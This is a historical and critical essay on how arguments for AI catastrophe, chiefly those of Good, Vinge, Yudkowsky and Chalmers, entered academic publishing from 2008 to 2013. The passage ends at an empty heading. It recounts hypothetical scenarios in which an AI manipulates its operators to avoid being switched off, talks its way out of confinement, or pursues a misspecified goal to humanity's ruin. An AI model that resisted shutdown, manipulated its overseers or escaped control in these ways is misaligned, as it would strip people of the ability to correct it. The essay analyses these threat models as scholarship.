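# How arguments about AI catastrophe entered academic print, 2008 to 2013

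## Where the arguments stood before 2008, and what peer review means here

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity usually rest on two claims. The first is that a machine good enough at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one until they far exceed human intelligence. Many writers call this the singularity. The second claim is that people would find such a machine hard to control. Until about 2008, advocates made these claims mostly on websites, mailing lists and blogs. Over the next five years they also made them in university-press books and academic journals, where philosophers and computer scientists answered them. The main texts are a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an article by the philosopher David Chalmers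 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (2010) that drew 26 commentaries, and two papers by Oxford authors in the journal *Minds and Machines* (2012).

### Good's argument of 1965

The first claim had been in academic print before. The British statistician I. J. Good gave talks on the subject in California in October 1962 and to an engineers' meeting in January 1963, and then wrote them up for the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a book series from Academic Press. The paper runs to nearly sixty pages, most of them about neurons, memory and meaning. The argument itself takes one paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

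1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

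The fourth step does not follow from the third without a further assumption. If people built the first machine, and it is better than people at design, then it can build something better than itself, but this establishes only one round of improvement. An explosion also requires each new machine to gain enough design ability to make another worthwhile improvement, and Good gave no reason why the gains should not shrink from round to round. Later advocates Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that an AI might meet diminishing returns once it had made the easiest improvements, though they still expected the process to be fast.

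Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be poor value, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no calculation to support the factor of two. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

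He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He was more accurate about its design, expecting a very large artificial neural net that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease. He wavered on whether such a machine would be welcome. He opened by writing that human survival depends on building one early. A few pages later he valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which another author had estimated at £100,000 million. He added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

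Good did not develop the condition about control in 1965, but he wrote more about it elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012), a blog post published under his screen name. The post quotes a 1959 report in which Good already described the explosion, named utopia and human extermination as possible outcomes, and said that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good explained why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid and too old to worry about their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted someone to found an association to study the question, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

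### Where the discussion went instead

That discussion took place outside the universities. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called Good's article "largely unappreciated at the time" and wrote that later discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and media, and workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. His quotation of Good stops just before the condition about control.

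Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, did the most to revive the idea. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later he read a longer essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), at a symposium sponsored by NASA. It appeared in both the agency's conference proceedings and the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

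Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in full, including the remark about control, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that locking it up would work, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find a way to talk itself free. He also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour more dangerous models. He thought competition would defeat a legal ban as well, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. These are recognisably the arguments of the later academic papers, though Vinge presented them as analogies and made little attempt to state their exact assumptions.

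Yudkowsky was one of Vinge's readers. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a later post to a mailing list, he recalled taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. Within months, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) sent *Sites* to the Extropians mailing list on 18 November. The message announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity" and an interim meaning of life, which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. The page gave a short argument about speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience time, and that machines of human ability take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which time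 the speed has passed every finite limit. Chalmers notes in discussing the passage that physics rules out the infinity. The argument also depends entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work.

Fear of catastrophe is hard to find in that announcement but appears in the later web documents. In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, whose stated mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky (2001), in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly" to describe AI systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. A solution had to keep working after the AI had improved itself far past the human level, so Yudkowsky excluded any method that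 relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, and advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.

*Creating Friendly AI* also contains an early version of what became a stock example. A sceptic imagines that an AI, asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky's answer in 2001 was hopeful. He argued that everyone who hears the story can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly, so people evidently have the mental equipment for such judgements, and an AI that fully understood this equipment might need no compromises in its design.

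No journal referee read any of this. The Institute published the text itself, printed praise from two sympathetic writers at the front, and asked "the academic and futurist communities" for comments. Self-publication also meant that the texts were not a stable record of their author's views. Yudkowsky later declared on his website that everything he had produced up to 2002 was "completely obsolete". Chalmers cites the 1996 page for its forecast of a singularity by 2021, but adds in a footnote that its author no longer endorses the estimate. An academic who wanted to argue with these ideas in, say, 2005 would first have had to find out which of them anyone still held.

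Much of the debate took place on mailing lists. The Extropians list dates from 1991. According to the introduction to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, its members included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and its archive holds about 130,000 messages. Academics did take part, but outside their journals. Other lists were narrower. The charter of the 1999 Singularitarian list, *LIST*, restricted membership and excluded debate about the singularity itself, since members were there to bring it about. SL4, another list on superintelligent AI, followed in 2000. Hanson came closer to academic practice when he collected several writers' replies to Vinge on a web page, *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*.

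From 2006 the discussion became easier for outsiders to find. In May the Institute held the first of its annual Singularity Summits, at Stanford University. The announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter among the speakers. An invitation to the 2009 Summit prompted Chalmers to think the matter through. In November 2006 Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky posted regularly and the two debated the intelligence explosion in late 2008. Yudkowsky started his own site, LessWrong, in February 2009, using his Overcoming Bias posts as its initial content.

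### The academic exceptions

Chalmers names a handful of academics who had written on the subject. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had published two books with university presses, *Mind Children* (Harvard, 1988) and a successor from Oxford ten years later. In the first he conceded that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but argued for building them anyway, because a culture that stops growing will sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it cannot survive. Bostrom published an article in the *International Journal of Future Studies* in 1998 and a paper on the ethics of advanced AI in a conference volume in 2003. Hofstadter contributed a sceptical chapter to an Oxford collection in 2005, after organising symposia at Indiana and Stanford. Hanson's piece on the economics of the singularity appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. University presses had printed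 the idea well before *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but the list includes no article in a philosophy journal or a regular AI journal, where a reply would have been likely.

Chalmers suggests that academics gave the idea so little attention "perhaps" because of its "highly speculative flavour", and he thinks this a shame. He offers no evidence for this explanation, but there is some. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) report that the astronomer Martin Rees, who himself writes about threats to human survival, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. They call his scepticism "perfectly reasonable" because the early claims had neither a formal framework nor observations behind them.

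Speculation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Good put the word in his title, wrote that he offered no apology for it, and still got into print. It probably mattered as much that the most active writers around 2000 worked outside universities and published their own work, so journals received few submissions.

### Kinds of review

In peer review, an editor asks referees, who are specialists other than the author, to judge a text before deciding whether to print it. The publications of 2008 to 2013 went through different forms of peer review, some of them lenient.

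The editors of a collection choose its subject and usually approach people whose work they already like. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who edited *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), wrote in their preface that it was a pleasure to gather papers "from our colleagues". Yudkowsky contributed a chapter. Goertzel had written one of the two endorsements at the front of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, and he became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. A university press will normally also ask outside readers about a proposal or manuscript, but they mostly judge whether the book as a whole deserves publication. A chapter's inclusion in such a book shows that the editors thought the author worth hearing, but it is weak evidence that an unsympathetic specialist checked the reasoning.

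An editor mainly checks that an invited commentary is short, relevant and civil. Most of the testing comes afterwards, when the person who wrote the target article (the article under discussion) replies. In its call for responses to Chalmers, which was open to any reader, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* promised editorial review for every submission but said only that longer papers "may also be sent for external peer review". A published commentary may therefore contain a bad argument that only Chalmers was expected to catch.

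An editor who plans a special issue may invite a paper and then send it to referees, who can find errors and require corrections. But the editor has already decided that the topic belongs in the journal and has pages to fill, and the paper doesn't have to compete for space with work on other subjects.

Conference referees work to a deadline, and there is commonly little chance of a second round of review. They also tend to come from the community that attends the conference. At a meeting on human-level AI, they will ask whether a paper is competent and interesting to people who expect human-level AI, but they are less likely to ask whether that expectation is sound.

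An ordinary journal submission faces the strictest review because nobody has asked for it. The editor can reject it without sending it to referees, and the referees, who often do not know the author's name, have no stake in whether it is published. They check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the author has answered the known objections. A careful referee reading Good's paragraph would have asked him why the gains should not shrink from one generation of machines to the next, though no referee in 1965 could have known whether they would.

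## The 2008 Oxford volume and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI

Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's case in *Global Catastrophic Risks* on 3 July 2008. Nick Bostrom edited the book with Milan Ćirković, an astrobiologist. Both were affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research institute at Oxford. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it caused roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. They recruited about 25 authors, including a federal judge and a risk specialist from the insurance market Lloyd's. The astronomer Martin Rees, who was very sceptical of the singularity, called the book "fascinating and provocative" in his foreword.

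Thirteen of the 22 chapters each deal with one danger. AI is the subject of chapter 15, after climate change and pandemics and just before experiments in high-energy physics, in a group that the editors labelled risks from unintended consequences. Other chapters cover supervolcanoes, asteroids, nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. The book placed AI alongside more respectable subjects than the mailing lists had, but the evidence about AI was of another kind. Geologists can estimate how often super-eruptions happen from the traces of past ones. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such record, but he argued that the lack of data made AI "more worrisome, not less". That is fair if AI is compared with physics experiments, where a well-tested theory puts a tiny upper bound on the danger. It gives no reason to rank AI above nuclear war, for which there is plenty of evidence, much of it alarming.

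### From draft to print

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for the volume, one on cognitive biases and one on AI, and posted drafts of both to eight mailing lists on 4 June 2006. In the message, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. He wrote that he had little time left for editing but could still correct "gross mistakes". The AI chapter was then titled "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk". By the next draft, dated 31 August (Yudkowsky, 2006), he had lengthened the title to include the possibility that AI would protect people from other dangers. The chapter was published as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), on pages 308 to 345. He also offers the text on his website under a free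 licence.

FHI's web page for the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), quotes a review in *Nature* that praised it as "a mine of peer-reviewed information". The review on record for the AI chapter was informal and came from the book's editors. In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) mentioned that they had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he was attacking. He found this awkward, because most of them had argued in conversation or in hurried emails. He chose a passage by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, because Hibbard had published it in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". The passage had in fact appeared in *Computer Graphics*, a periodical from the graphics group of a computing society. The editors' request gave readers an opposing view they could look up, but it also led Yudkowsky to pick his opponent partly for where Hibbard had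 published. He would have preferred to criticise AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, but thought it would take too much space to explain.

In the August draft, Yudkowsky thanks thirteen people for comments. They include both editors, Hibbard, and two people who had long debated these subjects with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel. He thanks no anonymous referees, though the publisher may have used some. The only change with a known cause is a footnote about Hibbard's objections, which came out of an argument on a mailing list.

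### Minds that are not human

Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would believe too early that they understood it. The first part of his chapter explains why they would make this mistake.

Yudkowsky argued that people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are so alike, and that this likeness does not extend to machines. He reasoned that if a complex biological trait needed ten genes, and half the population carried each of them, only one person in 1,024 would have the working trait, and natural selection would have little to act on. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal within a species. Before AI, every powerful intelligence people met was human, so they had no cause to notice how much their predictions depended on this likeness.

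Consciously believing that a mind is unlike ours does little to stop people from imagining it as human. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God can attend to many things at once. When these subjects retold stories about God, they described him doing one thing at a time. Another group made the same mistake, though less strongly, when the stories were about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp.

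He then asked his readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle inside another tiny circle that holds all biological life, and two AI designs might be less similar to each other "than you are to a petunia". Bostrom took up this picture in his 2012 paper on the goals of superintelligent machines. It shows that intelligence alone is no reason to assume an AI will resemble a person. But the size of the map doesn't determine which part of it engineers will reach. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of human writing, so these systems come from an unusual part of the map that contains a great deal of human thought. The map doesn't show whether they resemble people in their goals as well as in their conversation.

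Yudkowsky also wanted a definition of intelligence that was less based on humans. He proposed the "optimization process", a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". His example is a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict the driver's turns but can predict where the car will end up. Likewise, a chess player facing a much stronger opponent cannot predict the opponent's moves but can predict the loss. By this definition, a system is powerful to the degree that it can steer events into a narrow set of outcomes, even if nobody would call those outcomes wise.

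Yudkowsky thought people underrated the power of intelligence because the word makes them think of Einstein rather than the difference between humans and mice. They can then believe that a gun will always beat a clever opponent, "as if guns had grown on trees". He pictured the distance between a village idiot and Einstein as a small dot on the scale from an amoeba to a human.

Yudkowsky argued that people cannot predict what an AI will do from its power alone. He used the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it can. His example was the argument that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. He applied this to pessimists too. The argument that people should not build AI because it could wipe out humanity leaves out the AI's motive, as does the argument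 that people should build it because it could cure diseases.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could cause catastrophe without hating people. An AI that could rearrange matter on a large scale would do so according to its goal, and if that goal made no provision for people, then "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". To show how an AI might gain that power, he imagined a mind a million times faster than a human one, which would live through a year every 31 seconds. It might work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins from laboratories, and use them to build the first molecular machines, all in about a week. He stressed that this was only one path he had happened to think of.

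Yudkowsky's remark about atoms comes close to the fallacy he had warned against. It relies on the assumption that an AI would keep acquiring matter whatever its goal, but an AI with a modest goal might stop early. He needed to argue that very different goals would all lead an AI to seek resources, and the chapter contains only hints of that argument.

### Two ways to fail

Some people told Yudkowsky that giving an AI a good goal was pointless because a clever enough machine could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replied that they were again confusing ability with motive. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die, and an AI that cares about people likewise has a reason to keep caring about them. The AI might still damage its goals by accident when it changed itself. Yudkowsky suggested that it might verify its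 own changes, much as chip designers use machine-checked proofs to verify processors with 155 million transistors, but he did not work out how.

Yudkowsky divided the ways of getting an AI's goal wrong into philosophical failure, in which designers build what they meant to build but it benefits nobody, and technical failure, in which the system does not work as they think it does. He admitted that the border between them is thin.

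To illustrate philosophical failure, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, libertarianism, or some other favourite system, believing that it will make people happy. That belief may be wrong. An AI with the goal of making people happy could drop the system on discovering that it made them miserable, but an AI with the system itself as its goal would have no reason to. The programmer's mistake is to specify the means instead of the end. This lesson is useful to someone who knows the right end, but Yudkowsky did not say in the chapter what that would be.

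Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a proposal Hibbard made in 2001. Machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, with reinforcement when people were happy. Yudkowsky compared this with a story about the US Army, in which researchers train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network then sorts another 100 photographs without an error, but the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky conceded in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal.

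He expected the same thing to happen with smiles, but only after the AI had become too powerful for its designers to correct. While it is weak, it can produce smiling faces only by doing things that please people, so the designers see nothing wrong. Once it is powerful, it may find that tiny molecular smiley-faces satisfy its hard-wired test just as well, and fill the galaxy with them. Knowing what the designers had meant would not make a superintelligence correct itself, because "the code is the AI," as he wrote, and nothing in it checks the code against their intentions.

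Hibbard (2006) objected within a day of seeing the draft. He complained that Yudkowsky had confused his proposal with a primitive neural network, had assumed that a superintelligence would fail at distinctions trivial to any person, and had ignored a newer version of the idea from 2004, in which the machine keeps learning what happiness is from people's agreement. He put the second complaint more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), a web page that the printed footnote points to, writing that Yudkowsky needed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a face, which showed "preference for drama over reason".

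There is no contradiction if knowing a difference is separate from caring about it. A superintelligence could know that molecular smiley-faces are not people and still produce them, if the part that assigns value responded to both. Hibbard's 2001 plan had this weakness because the recogniser would be learned early and then left unchanged. His 2004 version is better protected. Yudkowsky was too quick to say that he saw no relevant difference between the two.

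In his next message, the most useful in the exchange, Hibbard (2006) asked whether reinforcement learning was supposed to lead inevitably to a failure of intelligence or of friendliness, and requested either a general argument or a stronger example. He specified the machine for that example. It should recognise human emotions as well as any person does and keep learning. It should count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill the sad, and average happiness over people, so that it has no reason to multiply them. It should also give unhappiness more weight than happiness. These conditions rule out the smiley-faces, but nearly every one is there to prevent a particular disaster, and Hibbard could not show that he had thought of every disaster. Yudkowsky's chapter did not include the general argument that Hibbard had requested.

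In his message of 7 June 2006, Hibbard repudiated the hard-wired recognition of emotions that he had proposed in 2001, though he was not sure that it would inevitably end badly. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's complaint again in a blog post, *Magical Categories*, to illustrate the mistake he had in mind. A later critique, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, revisits the dispute under the heading "The Smiley Tiling Berserker". Discussing a similar story about an AI that forces happiness on people, it objects to the "strange definition" of intelligence involved. Much of the dispute does depend on that definition. The scenario is absurd if intelligence includes good sense about what one's makers wanted, but possible if intelligence means the power to hit a target, in which case the scenario's likelihood depends on how the designers choose the target.

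### The chain reaction

These problems would matter less if designers had time to notice their mistakes, so Yudkowsky's argument depended on Good's claim that a self-improving machine could advance very fast. He contrasted such a machine with people, who acquire knowledge and skills but whose brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years, and with evolution, which improves organisms without much improving its own method. An AI, he argued, could rewrite the machinery that makes the improvements.

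Yudkowsky answered sceptics who pointed to the slow progress of AI research with a story from nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium layers in Chicago. Whether the pile could sustain a reaction depended on k, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. If k is below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi calculated that k would reach one between layers 56 and 57, and on 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team withdrew the last control rod in steps until the reaction sustained itself. The research had taken years, but the reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. Yudkowsky concluded that the speed of AI research is likewise no guide to the speed of a finished AI. He also saw a "huge difference" between one self-improvement that triggers 0.9994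 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006.

If each improvement leads to k more, a single improvement yields a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on, counting itself. When k is below one, this total is 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.9994, that is 1/0.0006, or about 1,667 improvements, after which the process stops. At k = 1.0006, the total has no limit, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,156 rounds.

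The two cases diverge slowly, though. After 1,156 rounds, the dying chain has produced about 830 improvements and the growing one about 1,670. How long that takes depends on the length of a round, which k does not determine. If a round takes a second, the growing chain doubles its pace in 19 minutes. If a round takes a day, because someone has to run an experiment or train a new system, doubling takes more than three years. A value of k just above one therefore makes an explosion sudden only if rounds are short, which Yudkowsky also has to assume.

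The gap in Good's argument reappears here, because k may fall as an AI uses up the easy improvements, whereas the first neutrons in Fermi's pile did not use up the easy fissions. Suppose k starts at 1.0006 and falls by one millionth in each round. It reaches one after 600 rounds, when the process is running only about 20 per cent faster than at the start, and from then on the process slows down. Improvements also differ in value much more than fissions of uranium do. If each improvement is worth 0.1 per cent less than those in the round before, their total value stays finite even though k remains at 1.0006 and their number grows for ever. Fermi could predict the critical layer because he had a theory and measurements, but nobody in 2008 could calculate k for an AI or say in what units to count the improvements.

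Besides the analogy with the atomic pile, Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think that ability can jump. First, human ancestors evolved under fairly steady selection, with no sudden enormous growth of the brain, yet they passed some threshold a few tens of thousands of years ago and went on from caves to skyscrapers. Second, investors might give a promising prototype a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make it a thousand times as intelligent, but noted that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, which suggests that a little more hardware can support much better software. Both arguments concern jumps driven from outside, by evolution or by money, so they do not show that self-improvement would keep going. Yudkowsky called large jumps likely but declined to give "narrow confidence intervals", and argued that assuming such jumps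 was in any case the prudent choice for a designer.

He soon defended the idea against Hanson in a blog debate in late 2008, which the institute reprinted as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, listed the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is roughly what k stands for, among the open questions. The threshold may also be less sharp than the one in Chicago. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a recent analysis, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case from humans doing almost all the research to AI doing most of it. If AI takes over the work gradually, k need not cross one at a particular moment.

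### One actor or nearly everyone

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for preventing an AI disaster by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or group defects, and he thought such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along, for instance enough of them to pass a law, and may take decades. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money concentrated in one place. He argued that which strategies can work depends on what AI systems turn out to be capable of.

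| What a hostile AI could do | What Friendly AI could do | What would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not cause a catastrophe alone | Protect people, if most AIs are Friendly | Most developers build safely |
| Not cause a catastrophe alone | Protect people, even if only one AI is Friendly | One project succeeds at some point |
| Destroy humanity, if it is first past some threshold | Prevent hostile successors, if it is first | The first project succeeds |
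| Destroy humanity, even if Friendly AIs resist | Not stop people from building more AIs | Every project succeeds, for ever |

In the last case, Yudkowsky wrote, humanity is doomed, because anyone who keeps dealing from a pack of cards will eventually deal the ace of clubs. He planned for the case above it, in which the first AI must be Friendly. He reasoned that a team prepared for a jump in progress can change its plan if none comes, but a plan made for slow progress fails completely if there is a jump.

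Yudkowsky's reasoning is sound within its limits, but he treats the preparation as harmless. A team that believes everything depends on the first AI has a motive to build it first, and so does any rival that believes the same. He considered how AI would interact with nanotechnology and with attempts to make people more intelligent, but gave little attention to how his strategy would affect other AI developers.

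Yudkowsky expected little from regulation. He thought the raw materials for AI were everywhere, "in your wristwatch, cellphone, and dishwasher", and that laptops would come to match earlier supercomputers. The barrier to dangerous AI was missing knowledge, not a need for the large, visible installations that nuclear weapons require. He would not have campaigned for limits on supercomputers, but he would not have put much effort into fighting them either.

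### Reviewers and later readers

Academic reviewers had a whole book to cover and gave the chapter little space. Baum (2009), who reviewed the volume for the journal *Risk Analysis*, summarised the chapter in one sentence, saying that AI is very difficult to assess but might eventually destroy humanity or, if it is "Friendly", protect it from all the other risks. He did not test the chapter's reasoning or mention the chain reaction or the argument with Hibbard. He was "particularly glad" that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which he called "exotic" risks without strong institutional support for research. He also wrote that some chapters were more authoritative than others and that several had missing references, but did not say which.

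Yudkowsky wrote that faith in neural networks trained by backpropagation, a method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, had been closer to alchemy than to engineering. Companies have since built today's leading AI systems from such networks, so as a forecast of what would work, the remark was badly wrong, and Good had come much closer in 1965. But the comparison was mainly a complaint that researchers didn't understand their methods, and Yudkowsky was right about that. He warned that they might arrive at powerful AI by accumulating methods that worked, without knowing how the whole system operated, and that better hardware would make this easier without making the result any safer. That is a fair description of how the field has advanced. He was wrong, however, to call the belief that large computers would be the key to AI "extremely questionable". The leading developers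 now depend on data centres too large to hide easily.

Yudkowsky's strategy has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that the plan for a small group to build a world-altering Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky's institute still held around 2013, was bad even given what people knew then. A small team working fast and in secret could easily overlook a problem that it had no means of recognising. Dai compares this with cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs, colleagues with every incentive to find mistakes have studied them, and some of the systems have still turned out years later to be insecure because an assumption in the proof was wrong. A Friendly AI would be far harder to check, and fewer people would check it. Dai had told the institute in 2004 that it might do more good by publicising the dangers and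 preparing to enhance human intelligence.

One commenter replies to Dai that these dangers are grave but unavoidable, because somebody will eventually build such an AI. The commenter argues that a large international project would probably do no better than Yudkowsky's institute would have done in 2010, and that more geniuses would not help much because they would speed up dangerous research along with safety work. The commenter still believes, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, that superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power. Another participant thinks the plan was bad only because the technical problem was so hard, and would have wanted a team with a truly reliable solution to use it. Dai answers that such a team could not have known its solution was reliable.

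The institute has changed its mind and now puts policy and communication ahead of research, according to a January 2024 strategy statement quoted by participants in the discussion. It wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. In the 2008 chapter's terms, this strategy is majoritarian at best, and unanimous if a single defector can cause the catastrophe.

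## Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky had explained an intelligence explosion by analogy with an atomic pile. David Chalmers restated the idea as a formal argument, with numbered premises that an opponent could accept or reject. He had been interested in these ideas since he was a student, and first heard the word "singularity" in 1997. After speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, he discussed them at the West Point military academy and with audiences in Delhi, Canberra, Tucson and Sydney. He lectured on them in Oxford on 10 May 2010, at an event that FHI organised with the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics.

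Later that year the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the 59-page article in a double issue. The Australian National University, where Chalmers then worked, lists it as peer-reviewed. He thanked six people for comments, among them Douglas Hofstadter, a sceptic, and Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute. He did not claim that the main ideas were new, but he wanted to test their foundations and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

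Part of the article suited a journal about consciousness. From page 41 on, Chalmers discusses the place of people in a world of superintelligent machines, and asks whether someone who moved their mind onto a computer would be conscious and would still be the same person. The journal's referees would know those questions well, but they would probably have had less experience with the kind of argument in the first half, which depends on rates of growth.

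### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. An "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
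3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a successful ban would be a defeater. Chalmers deliberately did not define a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

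Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods. These periods make the argument very hard to refute by waiting, and they are more cautious than the estimates of Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky, who had all expected results within decades.

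Chalmers called the first line the equivalence premise and gave two arguments for it. One is that if the brain is a machine, and people will be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves, the copy will be an AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human thought does things no algorithm can do, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that it does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replied that the argument does not require an ordinary computer program, so even if these critics were right, engineers could build machines on whatever principles the brain does use. John Searle and Ned Block had objected that a system could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent output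 would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

This leaves the view that something non-physical, which nobody can copy, affects what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he found little evidence for one this strong.

His other argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence much faster. He conceded that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or a great deal of luck. The concession matters because people can observe only a planet where evolution succeeded, and they can infer little from one success about how often it fails.

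Chalmers defended the extension premise, which goes from AI to AI+, by appealing to extendible methods, meaning methods that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain copying isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is a better candidate because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process, which is largely how companies have since improved language models. An opponent of the premise would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie at a limit, either of what is possible or of what people can build. Chalmers thought neither very plausible.

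### The proportionality thesis

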